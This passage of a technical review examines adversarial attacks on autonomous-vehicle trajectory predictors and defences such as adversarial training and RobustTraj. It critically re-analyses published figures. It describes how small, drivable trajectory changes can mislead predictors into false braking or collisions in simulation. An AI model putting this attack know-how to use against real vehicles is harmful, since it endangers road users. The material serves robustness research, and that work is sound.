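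That 4% rate is low, but the study has no comparison group. Drivers might also object to 4% of the original recordings, or to no more than 4% of the search attack's trajectories. A changed trajectory may also obey the rules without keeping the original manoeuvre, for example if the car turns right where it had gone straight.

Cao and colleagues also tried to measure behaviour change by its effect on other traffic. Their sensitivity metric estimates how strongly one vehicle's trajectory influences the planned motion of another, averaged over all vehicles within 5 metres. They take the difference in this metric between the perturbed and recorded trajectories. They also compare the shapes of the two histories, using measures such as the area between them and the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one curve and a dog the other without either turning back.

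| | Search attack | Opt-init | Opt-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sensitivity | 2.33 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.249 | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Area between the paths | 0.889 | 0.593 | 0.305 |

All three measures favour AdvDO over the search attack. This fits one of the paper's illustrations, in which the search attack makes a car that was driving straight swerve left. The ranking is easier to accept than the numbers. Cao and colleagues don't give the sensitivity of the recorded trajectories, so it is unclear whether a change of 1.12 is small. The 5-metre radius also leaves out most of the traffic that would react. If the radius is measured between the cars' centres, two 4.5-metre cars in the same lane would be half a metre apart at that distance. A car on an empty road could also turn left instead of going straight without changing the measure.

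The shape measures, Fréchet distance and area, ignore timing, so a car that brakes hard along its recorded path scores almost the same as one that keeps its speed. The control-input attacks of Schumann and colleagues seem to have worked mainly by changing speed, which these measures would miss.

None of these measures uses evidence of how real drivers continued after moving in the same way. A tester with a large dataset could collect the recorded histories most similar to the perturbed one, in similar places on the road, and compare their futures with the forecast. If many of those cars did what the predictor forecast, the forecast was reasonable even though the original car did something else. If hardly any did, the predictor made a mistake, whether or not the original future was still reachable.

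## How much error feasible perturbations cause

Feasible perturbations increase a predictor's average error by between almost nothing and 7 metres, depending on the study. Differences in how strictly the studies limit perturbations, how well they search for them, and how they score forecasts each explain part of this range. Some of the added error reflects a reasonable change in the forecast, because a car that has changed its recent motion may really be heading somewhere else.

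### Limits taken from recorded driving

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests. They used the search attack, with its default 1-metre limit, against three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. On nuScenes, they also tested a version of Trajectron++ that receives a map. The attack had access to the predictor's parameters and targeted a single forecast.

| Predictor and dataset | ADE, clean / attacked (m) | FDE, clean / attacked (m) | Rise in ADE |
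|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, ApolloScape | 1.97 / 7.14 | 3.18 / 10.74 | 262% |
| FQA, ApolloScape | 2.37 / 5.64 | 3.82 / 8.78 | 138% |
| Trajectron++, ApolloScape | 1.31 / 7.11 | 2.28 / 10.8 | 443% |
| GRIP++, NGSIM | 7.29 / 9.24 | 12.8 / 16.5 | 27% |
| FQA, NGSIM | 5.44 / 7.05 | 9.45 / 12.2 | 30% |
| Trajectron++, NGSIM | 2.31 / 9.64 | 4.49 / 16.9 | 317% |
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 5.46 / 8.32 | 10.3 / 15.4 | 52% |
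| FQA, nuScenes | 5.28 / 7.83 | 10.0 / 14.4 | 48% |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 5.31 / 8.73 | 11.2 / 17.1 | 64% |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 2.69 / 6.81 | 5.39 / 11.8 | 153% |

They report that ADE rose by 167% on average and FDE by 150%. Averaging the ten rises in the table gives 154% and 134%, so they must have averaged in some other way. The large rises for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape and NGSIM pull the average up. ADE rose by less than 65% in half of the ten model-dataset pairs.

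Zhang and colleagues also count 62.2% of the attacks as likely to affect an AV, because the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane's width. That share probably includes forecasts that were already this wrong without an attack. On NGSIM, GRIP++'s forecasts without an attack are on average 5.30 metres behind the true positions, so the average deviation is already above the threshold before an attack pushes the forecasts further back. The attack that pushes them forward still leaves them 3.76 metres behind.

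For nuScenes, the earlier toy predictor gives an estimate of how much of the added deviation is ordinary extrapolation. If a car is driving straight at constant speed, the largest sideways bulge that the lateral jerk limit allows would move the predictor's straight-line forecast by 0.74 metres on average. The jerk limit along the road is looser and allows shifts of 49, 98, 98 and 49 centimetres over the four observed positions, which move the forecast by 2.7 metres. No other perturbation within these limits moves the forecast further.

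The table below lists these values next to the changes in directional deviation that Zhang and colleagues measured on nuScenes, averaged over left and right and over forward and back.

| Predictor | Sideways shift (m) | Shift along the road (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation (calculated) | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| FQA | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| GRIP++ | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Trajectron++ | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 2.2 | 4.1 |

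FQA begins its forecast with such an extrapolation, and its forecast shifts about as far as the toy predictor's. GRIP++'s forecast also shifts about as far as the toy predictor's along the road. For these two models, much of the added error on nuScenes therefore looks like a reasonable response to a car that seemed to change speed. Trajectron++'s forecast shifts three times as far sideways as an extrapolated one would, which is better evidence of fragility. The comparison is rough because how far an attacker can feasibly perturb a trajectory depends on whether the car is already turning or braking.

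The NGSIM results support the same conclusion. NGSIM has the tightest acceleration limits of the three datasets, and the attack added less than 2 metres of ADE to GRIP++ and FQA there. It added 7.3 metres to Trajectron++, which had the lowest error of the three models on clean data but the highest under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Trajectron++ computes many features from the whole history, so a change to any position affects them.

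On ApolloScape, they also tightened the displacement limit from 1 metre to 0.2:

| | 1-metre limit | 0.2-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 86% |
| Increase in FDE | 206% | 80% |
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 1.31 m |
| Average deviation forward or back | 6.31 m | 1.40 m |
| Deviations above 1.85 m | 53.6% | 27% |

Sideways deviation roughly halved, while deviation along the road fell by more than three quarters. This is probably because the limits on lateral acceleration and jerk already kept sideways shifts small, so the displacement limit had mattered mostly along the road. Extending the attack over 3 seconds of forecasts also weakened it, but by less, and ADE still rose by 142%.

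Even without an attack, ADE was 31% higher in scenes where the average acceleration exceeded 1 m/s² than in other scenes. Under attack, the difference was 20%. In one such scene, a car brakes for a stop sign after the observed history ends, and all three models predict that it will continue at a steady speed.

### When the limits are the same and the search differs

Cao and colleagues compared the search attack with AdvDO on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They ran the search attack with its original limits and again with the corrected limits from real vehicles. These are the results for AgentFormer with a map:

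| Attack | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate | Off-road rate | Histories over the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 3.81 | 28.2% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Search attack | 2.34 | 4.78 | 34.3% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Search attack, corrected limits | 1.88 | 3.89 | 29.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AdvDO, present state fixed (Opt-end) | 2.23 | 4.54 | 34.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| AdvDO, first state fixed (Opt-init) | 3.39 | 5.75 | 44.0% | 10.4% | 0% |

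AgentFormer without a map and both versions of Trajectron++ showed the same pattern. The corrected search attack added at most 7 centimetres to the ADE of any model, and Opt-init added between 1.3 and 1.6 metres.

AdvDO shows that perturbations can be harmful even within realistic limits, because its histories also stay within the curvature limit. The corrected search attack alone would suggest otherwise. But the two methods differ in more than how they search, so it's worth checking whether AdvDO was less constrained.

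One candidate is displacement, which the search attack limits strictly and AdvDO only penalises lightly. AdvDO can therefore make larger changes, but it seems to have made smaller ones. The average Fréchet distance from the recording was 0.143 for Opt-init, well below that of the original search attack. The Fréchet distance between two paths is at least the gap between their end points, so if the figures are in metres, Opt-init moved the car's present position by at most about 14 centimetres on average. A few scenes could still have had very large shifts, because Cao and colleagues don't report the maximum. Yin and colleagues also object that AdvDO's path gradually drifts away from the original, which leaves an unnatural join with the recorded future.

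The number of search steps may matter more. Cao and colleagues ran every attack for 30 steps, while Zhang and colleagues used up to 100, with the optimiser Adam and a learning rate of 0.01. Adam moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate per step, here about a centimetre. If Cao and colleagues kept the same optimiser and learning rate, 30 steps could shift a position by only about 30 centimetres in each coordinate, before the scaling shrank that shift.

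Slow cars could be another cause, because noise distorts curvature estimates most at low speed. With positions recorded half a second apart, a 1-centimetre position error at 0.5 m/s changes the estimate by up to 0.32 per metre, which exceeds the maximum curvature a car can steer. If a recorded history breaks the curvature limit before the attack begins, the search attack may find no permitted perturbation at all. AdvDO is less likely to have this problem because it first fits a smooth trajectory to the recording.

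The Opt-end results are the clearest sign that the search is at fault. These histories lie closest to the recordings on most similarity measures, so most of them should fall within the search attack's 1-metre limit. Yet Opt-end added 0.40 metres to AgentFormer's ADE, eight times as much as the corrected search attack. Some doubt remains because the corrected attack may have excluded some of the Opt-end histories if it kept its limits on jerk, which AdvDO doesn't have.

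Differences in scoring complicate comparisons with the earlier paper. On nuScenes, the uncorrected search attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ with a map by 4.12 metres in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but by only 0.65 metres in Cao and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues score the single most probable path. Cao and colleagues use the nuScenes challenge metrics and may have scored the best of five paths, since their clean errors for AgentFormer nearly match the best-of-5 errors in the original AgentFormer paper. If so, an attack had to worsen all five paths to raise the error much. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, warn that even slight differences in how papers calculate their metrics can have a major effect on the results.

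Error also grows differently over the forecast in the two predictors. If a forecast drifts from the true path at a constant rate over 12 steps, its FDE is about 1.85 times its ADE. Under Opt-init, the ratio was 1.7 for AgentFormer with a map and 2.7 for Trajectron++ with a map (FDE 8.56 metres, ADE 3.20 metres). Trajectron++ builds its forecast step by step from the car's current state, so its errors take time to build up, while AgentFormer can be wrong from the first step.

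### What a map changes

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving predictors a map, since the attacker can't alter it by driving differently. They write that the map lowers the ADE of Trajectron++ by 22% on clean histories and by 31% under attack, which would mean that it helps more under attack. But their table shows the clean error falling by 49%, from 5.31 to 2.69 metres, and the error under attack falling by 22%, from 8.73 to 6.81 metres.

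Three studies tested predictors both with and without a map, and in each the error added by the attack can be calculated:

| Study and predictor (nuScenes) | ADE added without map (m) | ADE added with map (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Trajectron++ | 3.42 | 4.12 |
| Yin and colleagues, Trajectron++ | 3.47 | 3.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, Trajectron++ | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Cao and colleagues, AgentFormer | 1.61 | 1.56 |

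A map makes forecasts more accurate with or without an attack, but it hardly changes how much error the attack adds. It could still protect an AV, because the forecast's total error affects the planner. In tests by Li and colleagues, attempts to fake a manoeuvre succeeded about half as often against the predictor with a map. They counted an attempt as successful when the error passed a fixed threshold, which is harder to reach when the error before the attack is lower.

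### Left turns with the strictest limits

Schumann and colleagues tested the widest range of constraints on a single predictor, Trajectron++, using left turns from a driving simulator. The table shows their attacks on ADE, which could move each position at most 0.9 metres from the position recorded at the same moment.

| What the attack perturbs | ADE (m) | Largest displacement (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
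|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | – | 0.5 |
| Positions, without dynamic limits | 4.045 | 0.77 | 53.4 |
| Positions, with the search attack's limits | 3.073 | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| Control inputs | 1.030 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| Control inputs, with the future constrained too | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The two attacks on positions imply average accelerations of about five times gravity, so their errors only show Trajectron++'s performance on input that no driver could produce. Among the attacks a car might be able to carry out, ADE rose at most ninefold without the constraint on the future. With the constraint, it rose about twofold for the attack in the last row.

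Even the twofold rise in ADE may not mean the predictor made a mistake, because ADE is measured against the recorded future in every row, including the last. Small changes to the controls build up over time, so the largest displacement probably comes at the end of the history. If a car is 15 centimetres from its recorded position when the forecast begins, and then moves as it did in the recording, it stays 15 centimetres away. A perfect forecast of that car would have an ADE of 0.15 metres, slightly more than the 0.135 metres the attack added.

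The other attacks on control inputs also added about as much error as their largest displacement. Without the constraint on the future, the largest displacement was 0.84 metres and the added ADE was 0.92 metres. The attack on FDE with the future constrained moved the car by up to 0.46 metres and added 0.47 metres of error. Attacks on positions added error of four to five times their largest displacement. Schumann and colleagues note the close correlation between perturbation size and error, and propose to study it further by varying the limits on displacement and on the controls.

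Simple extrapolation would have done worse than Trajectron++ here. If a car gains 0.84 metres over the 1.1 seconds of history through steady extra acceleration, it is also moving about 1.5 m/s faster at the end. Carrying that extra speed forward for 1.2 seconds adds about 1.8 metres to the ADE, twice the increase for Trajectron++. The model had trained on many similar left turns and may have learned how such turns usually continue.

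Feasible perturbations can cause larger errors than this. In the roundabout study by Schumann and colleagues, the same kind of attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ by about 20 times the permitted displacement. A longer forecast would increase that ratio even for straight-line extrapolation, so two such ratios are comparable only if the forecasts are the same length. The dataset evidently matters as much as the constraint, and a result from one type of junction is weak evidence for a general claim about robustness.

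### Perturbations computed for another model

An attacker who lacks the AV's predictor could compute a path against a different model and hope that it works. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ApolloScape. They divided the error on the tested model by the error on the model used to compute the path, and averaged this ratio over their six objectives:

| Model under test | Path from FQA | Path from GRIP++ | Path from Trajectron++ |
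|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | – | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | – | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | – |

About 90% of transferred paths raise the error, as noted earlier, but these scores suggest that the paths often lose much of their effect in transfer. The scores also slightly overstate the effect that remains, because the ratio uses the total error and not the added error. Judging by its clean errors, Trajectron++ would score about 7% or 8% with no perturbation, so about half of its score under transfer is ordinary prediction error. Zhang and colleagues think that Trajectron++ resists transferred paths because it uses features that the other models ignore.

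Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing added errors. They found that paths computed against a predictor with or without a map kept at least 77% of their effect on the other version. Paths also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++. Both groups see this as a sign that an attacker doesn't need the exact model, but the results support that best when the substitute closely resembles the target.

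Imperfect knowledge of the traffic weakens the attack much less. In 75 ApolloScape scenes tested by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker used GRIP++ to forecast how other road users would move over the next 3 seconds, then computed a path from those forecasts. The attack was 95% as effective as one that used the true movements.

### Effects on the planner

Larger forecast errors matter only if the AV acts on them. When Cao and colleagues weighted each error by its effect on the planner's cost, the rise in ADE under Opt-init shrank from 70–85% to 40–53%. The attack thus added proportionally more error where the planner was less sensitive to it. This is unsurprising, since the attack maximised unweighted ADE without accounting for the AV's plans.

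Attacks aimed in a chosen direction can have a greater effect with less error. Zhang and colleagues' fake lane change needed an average sideways error of only 1.27 metres to make Apollo's planning logic require braking at 12 m/s². An ordinary car's tyres can't provide that much deceleration, so the AV would brake as hard as it could and might still overshoot its planned stopping point.

Zhang and colleagues describe two more cases against GRIP++ in their supplement, each with a 1-metre limit and a 3-second attack. In one, a car about 10 metres ahead of the AV holds a nearly constant speed in the recording. After the attack, its speed fluctuates slightly and the forecasts fall short by 2.99 metres on average, up from 0.22. At one step the forecast path is only half as long as before the attack, and the planner slows the AV to avoid a collision, although the car ahead isn't braking. How hard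 the AV brakes depends on the gap between the cars.

In the other case, a car is moving into the AV's lane, and the attack hides this. The predictor forecasts that the car will continue straight ahead, so the AV recognises the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it would without the attack. At 15 m/s, the AV covers almost 38 metres in that time. Part of the delay may be a reasonable response to the altered trajectory, though, because the displacement limit lets the attacker keep the car up to a metre further from the AV's lane, and less sideways movement is weaker evidence of a lane change.

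When the researchers reproduced a fake lane change on Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator, the AV braked in response to the false forecast. This experiment comes closest to testing a complete production-style system, but it covers only one simulated scenario, and the researchers don't report how hard the AV braked or how often the attack failed.

In their 150 simulated scenes, Cao and colleagues counted how often the AV left the road as well as how often it collided:

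| Planner and outcome | One 6-second plan | New plan every 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, collisions | 26 | 12 |
| Optimising, collisions | 10 | 7 |
| Optimising, AV leaves the road | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner keeps the AV in the middle of its lane, so it never leaves the road but can't swerve to avoid an oncoming car. The optimising planner can swerve, so it collides less often but sometimes leaves the road instead. A false forecast can cause quite different accidents depending on the planner, and counting only collisions would make the optimising planner look much safer than it was.

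These counts have no baseline, because Cao and colleagues don't report how often the same planners crashed or left the road without an attack, and a simple research planner may well do both. One of their illustrated accidents also depends on the simulation: the AV stops for a false forecast, and a car that can't brake because it is replaying its recorded path hits it from behind. The results show that feasible perturbations can lead to accidents in simulation, but not how many of the accidents the perturbations caused.

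### Tests on newer predictors

Most of these numbers are for GRIP++, FQA, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which date from 2019 to 2021. Some newer attacks still target these older models. For example, Li and colleagues used GRIP++ and Trajectron++ in 2026.

*STEP*, a benchmarking platform that trains and tests predictors under identical conditions, is the main exception. It includes attacks on positions and on control inputs, and it supports Trajectron++ and AgentFormer as well as more recent models such as ADAPT, AutoBot, FJMP, MTR and Wayformer. Using the platform, Schumann and colleagues report that current state-of-the-art models are vulnerable to targeted attacks, so newer designs have not removed the problem. They also found weaknesses under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data without any attacker.

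ADAPT and FJMP, however, were already two years old when *STEP* appeared. No one appears to have published results for physically feasible attacks on a predictor first released in 2025 or 2026, so how much error they cause in the newest models is unknown.

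## Adversarial training of trajectory predictors

Recorded driving is mostly smooth, so a predictor trained on it gets few examples of cars that keep changing their acceleration, as cars on adversarial trajectories tend to do. One remedy is to add such histories to the training data. Adversarial training does this by searching for the most harmful perturbation of each example. Perturbing the examples at random takes less computation.

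### Random perturbations within the constraints

Zhang and colleagues chose the method that needs less computation. During training, they added a random perturbation to a randomly chosen half of the trajectories, within the same limits on displacement, speed, acceleration and jerk as in their search attack. They also doubled the maximum number of training iterations. They then attacked the retrained predictors on ApolloScape, assuming an attacker who knew about the defence.

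Trajectron++'s error under attack fell by 24%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its complex network had overfitted the training data and that the perturbations reduced the overfitting. When they also smoothed the trajectories, error under attack fell by 26% on average over the three predictors, while clean error rose by 11%. In the false lane change, the combination cut the average leftward deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and halved the planner's braking from 12 to 6 m/s². It did not help when the attack hid a real lane change, because that history was already smooth.

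Random perturbations work better on trajectories than one might expect from images. In the toy predictor, which extends the last two positions in a straight line, shifts of up to half a metre can move the forecast sideways by as much as 7 metres on average. Random shifts within the same limit typically move it by 2.9 metres, about 40% of the worst case. If every number in a 224-by-224 colour photograph mattered equally, random noise would typically have only about 0.15% of the worst-case effect. But the search attack's limits shrink jagged perturbations, so the random examples used in training were probably much milder than the toy calculation suggests.

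Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, also tried random perturbations, constrained only by a displacement limit. Under an attack on ADE, the error fell by 22% on Argoverse 2, 11% on Argoverse 1 and only 2% on ApolloScape. Under an attack that pushed the forecast forward, the error on Argoverse 2 rose from 3.17 to 4.24 metres. The 24% for Trajectron++ is therefore close to the best this method has achieved.

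Zhang and colleagues decided against full adversarial training because it requires a lot of computation. They also expected it to generalise poorly between attack goals, so that a model trained against sideways errors might still be vulnerable to attacks that cause errors along the road. They did not test either concern.

### One training step

Full adversarial training tackles the min-max objective, min_θ E[ max_(δ∈C) L(P_θ(X + δ), Y) ], by alternating between its two parts:

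1. Draw a batch of recorded histories X with their futures Y.
2. Hold θ fixed and run a few steps of PGD to find a harmful perturbation δ for each history.
3. Hold δ fixed, compute the loss of the forecast from X + δ against the recorded future Y, and adjust θ to reduce it.
4. Discard δ and draw the next batch. When the same history comes up again, the model has changed, so the search starts afresh.

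Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, because it also runs the predictor and differentiates the result. Adding two PGD steps per training step therefore roughly triples the computation, and adding 20 would multiply it by about 21.

Holding δ fixed while updating θ is sound if the search has found the true maximum, because a small change in θ then changes the worst-case loss at the same rate as the loss at that δ. If the search misses the maximum, the update reduces the loss on a perturbation that is not the worst case.

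### Why the plain method does poorly

Cao and colleagues tried this plain version in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. With a displacement limit of 0.5 metres, it reduced AgentFormer's ADE under attack from 5.09 to 3.81 metres but raised the clean ADE from 1.86 to 2.52 metres. They give three reasons for this poor trade-off.

The PGD search for adversarial perturbations is weak because the predictor draws random codes, and each draw produces a different gradient. This is a bigger problem for training than for attacks, because a model trained on barely harmful perturbations remains vulnerable to a better search.

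The predictor can also learn to ignore a noisy history. AgentFormer is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a model that generates an output from a given input, here the history, and a random latent code. During training, the code comes from a network whose input includes the true future. If the history is unreliable, the decoder, which generates the predicted path, can rely on the code instead. When the predictor is in use, the future is unknown, so the code has to come from the history alone.

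Cao and colleagues demonstrate the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their CVAE receives the top-left quarter of an image, which corresponds to the trajectory history, and generates the other three quarters. When trained on clean images, the model completes the digit that the quarter came from, but when trained with adversarial noise on the quarters, it draws the same digit for every quarter if the latent code is fixed.

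To measure this, they generated ten completions for each of the 10,000 test images and had a separate classifier estimate the probability that each completion showed the original digit. This probability fell as the noise increased, and adversarial noise lowered it more than salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

The demonstration shows that a CVAE can collapse in this way, but AgentFormer did not collapse nearly that far. A predictor that ignored the history could not distinguish a parked car from one doing 10 m/s, even though their positions over the next 6 seconds differ by 32.5 metres on average. The adversarially trained model's clean ADE of 2.52 metres means that it still used most of the information in the history. Cao and colleagues also prove that an encoder with no limit on how much it amplifies changes can turn a small perturbation into an arbitrarily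 large one, but the proof does not establish that this happens in a trained predictor.

Finally, some loss of clean accuracy follows from the objective itself. Suppose the toy predictor multiplies the car's apparent sideways velocity by a weight w before extending it into the future. With w = 1 it trusts the velocity fully, and with w = 0 it assumes that the car will stay at its present sideways position. If the car moves sideways by s at each half-second step and the displacement limit is ε, the worst average sideways error is

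6.5(1 − w)s + ε(1 + 13w)

The first term is the error from underestimating real motion, and the second is the error the attacker can add. Raising w reduces the total only if s is greater than 2ε. With a limit of 0.5 metres, training against the worst case therefore makes the predictor ignore any sideways motion slower than 2 m/s. A typical lane change takes about five seconds and has a sideways speed of about 0.7 m/s, so the trained predictor would miss it. For a car drifting at that speed, training would raise the clean error from zero to 2.3 metres and lower the error under attack from 7 metres to 2.8.

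The predictor should still rely on forward speed, because a car at 10 m/s covers 5 metres per step, far more than the attacker can disguise.

### What RobustTraj changes

Cao and colleagues' method, RobustTraj, has four parts. The first, which they call the deterministic attack, removes randomness from the search by using the mean latent code Ẑ every time instead of drawing one. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* credits Cao and colleagues with finding that this makes the search more effective.

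They compared it with two other attacks that avoid sampling. One changes the distribution of the latent code as much as possible, and the other does the same to the encoded history f(X). Neither targets the forecast directly, and both did less damage to a normally trained model.

A regularisation term penalises the distance between the encoded versions of the perturbed and original histories, ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖, to discourage the encoder from amplifying the perturbation. An encoder could reduce this penalty to zero by giving every history the same code, which would discard all information about the car, but the prediction loss prevents that. The paper gives the penalty a weight β of 0.1. Raising β to 10 increased the clean ADE from 2.29 to 2.57 metres and left the error under attack almost unchanged, at 3.76 and 3.79 metres.

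The third part adds the ordinary training loss on the unperturbed history. In the toy calculation, giving this loss the same weight as the adversarial one halves the speed below which the predictor ignores sideways motion, from 2 to 1 m/s. Cao and colleagues also see this loss as an anchor, because the recorded histories stay fixed while the perturbed ones change with the model throughout training.

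The last part enlarges the training set with new trajectories from a kinematic bicycle model. For each road user, the method picks a random direction (forward, back, left or right) and adjusts the acceleration and the rate of change of curvature to push the trajectory that way. It penalizes trajectories that bring road users close to one another, and caps displacement so that road users stay in their lanes.

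The complete method first finds

δ* = argmax_(δ∈C) ‖P_θ(X + δ, Ẑ) − Y‖²

for histories from both the recorded and the enlarged data, and then adjusts θ to minimise

L(X + δ*, Y) + L(X, Y) + β‖f(X + δ*) − f(X)‖

L is the predictor's usual training loss, which still involves random codes. The two steps therefore optimise different quantities, whereas in the plain method they optimise the same one. The search looks for a large error in one representative path, and the update improves the whole distribution of paths.

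The vehicle model does not constrain δ*. The permitted set limits only how far each coordinate may move, not speed, acceleration or curvature, and a limit of 0.5 metres per coordinate allows a diagonal shift of 0.71 metres. The attack can therefore make a drivable trajectory from the enlarged data undrivable.

### Which parts matter

Cao and colleagues measured each part's contribution using mini-AgentFormer, a lighter version of AgentFormer that uses no map and has one transformer layer instead of two. They trained a separate model for each displacement limit.

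| Training of mini-AgentFormer | Clean ADE, 0.5 m / 1 m limit | ADE under attack, 0.5 m limit | ADE under attack, 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 2.05 / 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 / 2.78 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| With the deterministic attack | 2.61 / 2.55 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| + regularisation | 2.29 / 2.31 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| + loss on clean data | 2.23 / 2.19 | 3.71 | 3.83 |
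| + augmentation | 2.14 / 2.11 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

Most of the robustness comes from the deterministic attack. At the 1-metre limit, training with it lowered the error under attack by 4.85 metres compared with plain adversarial training, and the other three parts together removed another 0.53 metres. Training with one of the weaker sampling-free attacks still brought the error down to between 4.7 and 4.8 metres, so removing the random draws matters more than the exact target of the search.

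The other parts of RobustTraj mainly restore clean accuracy. Regularisation recovers the most, about 30 centimetres at the 0.5-metre limit. Augmentation, the only part that uses vehicle dynamics, recovers 9 centimetres and barely affects the error under attack.

During training, the inner search takes only two PGD steps. The tests use 20, the number at which the attack stopped finding larger errors. The test search should be stronger than the training search, since a model could otherwise look robust merely because the test was as weak as the training. Cao and colleagues found that training with one step gave worse results than training with two or more, which all gave similar results. They attribute this to adaptive step sizes, which let even a short search use the whole displacement limit.

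### Results on full-size predictors

The full AgentFormer, which uses map data, shows the same pattern. The table reports results for the best of five predicted paths on nuScenes and includes a test with the search attack.

| Training of AgentFormer | Clean ADE, 0.5 m / 1 m | ADE under attack, 0.5 m / 1 m | ADE under search attack, 0.5 m / 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 1.86 / 1.86 | 5.09 / 8.57 | 2.62 / 3.34 |
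| Data augmentation | 2.10 / 2.08 | 4.35 / 7.22 | – |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 / 2.56 | 3.81 / 6.81 | 2.86 / 3.52 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 / 1.95 | 2.73 / 2.86 | 2.14 / 2.21 |

At the 0.5-metre limit, RobustTraj cuts the error under attack by 46% and raises clean error by less than 3%. At 1 metre, the share of forecasts that count as misses falls from 88% to 51%, and the off-road rate from 30% to 7%. (The best earlier defence, augmentation combined with smoothing, had an ADE of 6.62 metres at this limit. RobustTraj's error is 57% lower, although the paper's text says 45%.)

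The data augmentation row is meant to reproduce the method of Zhang and colleagues, but it may be a different method. Cao and colleagues describe it as augmentation with adversarial examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues used random perturbations.

The 1-metre result is surprisingly good. In one example, two cars drive along a straight road at 10 m/s and 12.7 m/s, and the faster one is 2 metres further along when the forecast begins. By moving each position by at most 1 metre, an attacker can make either car's four-position history match that of a car driving at 11.3 m/s. A predictor that returns one path must then give both cars the same forecast. If the cars hold their speeds, their futures are on average 10.7 metres apart, so the predictor's average error over the two cars is at least 5.3 metres. No training method can avoid this error unless something else in the scene reveals the speed.

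Best-of-five scoring probably explains how RobustTraj gets its error below 3 metres. Five paths spread evenly over the possible speeds would include one within about a metre of the truth. The attack also seems to target the path from the mean code, while the score uses the best of five paths from random codes, so the search may have missed histories that would worsen the score further. Spreading the paths makes sense when the history is ambiguous, but a planner still has to allow for five quite different futures.

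The search attack is a more independent test because RobustTraj was not trained against it. Its extra limits make it much weaker. At the 1-metre limit, it increases the undefended AgentFormer's ADE by 1.48 metres instead of 6.71. It increases RobustTraj's ADE by 0.26 metres.

In this test, AgentFormer performs worse with plain adversarial training than with no defence. The training reduces the error that the attack adds from 1.48 to 0.96 metres, but it raises clean error by a larger amount, 0.70 metres. Training against a very strong attack can therefore do more harm than good when the attacks that a car could actually carry out are weaker.

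At the 0.5-metre limit, plain adversarial training lowers average error only if more than about a third of all histories are adversarial. For RobustTraj, the threshold is about 2%, or about 9% against the weaker search attack. Attacks in real traffic would surely be much rarer than that, so the case for adversarial training depends on rare large errors doing more harm than frequent small ones.

RobustTraj also made Social GAN more robust. ADE under attack at the 1-metre limit fell from 20.15 to 6.94 metres, but clean ADE rose from 4.80 to 5.07 metres. These numbers warrant some caution because the undefended model's clean FDE is 5.52 metres, only 15% above its ADE, whereas errors normally grow much more towards the end of a forecast.

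In the planner test, Cao and colleagues attacked consecutive AgentFormer forecasts using perturbations of up to 1 metre. The planner samples candidate paths, optimises the AV's motion and replans as the scene unfolds. The AV collided in ten cases when it used the model trained on recorded data and in none when it used RobustTraj. In one illustrated scene, it still collided when it used a model trained with augmentation and smoothing.

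They do not report how many scenes they simulated. The ten also appear to be cases where the original model had failed, and almost any different model would avoid some of those collisions by chance. Avoiding all ten is encouraging, but a count of any new collisions that RobustTraj caused in the remaining scenes would make the result more convincing.

### Adding labels for driving behaviour

Jiao and colleagues point out that a trajectory predictor has only future positions to guide adversarial training, whereas an image classifier has class labels. Their method, semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training (SSAT), therefore gives the predictor additional targets that describe how the car is being driven, and trains it to predict them correctly under attack.

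SSAT uses the feature extractor of LaneGCN, a 2020 predictor that represents lanes and road users as a graph. An encoder compresses its 128 features to 10 numbers:

- *Along the road.* One number represents time headway, the time between the car in front passing a point and this car passing it.
- *Sideways.* Three numbers give the probabilities that the car will go straight, move left or move right, where moving covers both turns and lane changes.
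- *Everything else.* The remaining numbers hold whatever other information the forecast needs.

A decoder then predicts the future path from these 10 numbers. The idea is that an attack along the road should mainly disturb the headway number and leave the sideways ones stable, so the decoder is less likely to respond to a false change of speed by predicting a false lane change.

Only some cars have labels, because headway requires a car in front, and Jiao and colleagues label the sideways manoeuvre only when the driver's intention is clear for long enough. Where a label is missing, they require only that the encoder's numbers follow a plausible overall distribution. In Argoverse 1, headway fits a log-normal distribution with a median of about 1.1 seconds. Small networks called discriminators learn to tell the encoder's numbers from random samples of the intended distribution, and the encoder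 learns to produce numbers they can't tell apart from those samples.

Each training step attacks the target vehicle with PGD and uses the result only if the forecast error exceeds a threshold. The loss compares the forecast with the recorded future and the encoded behaviour with the labels:

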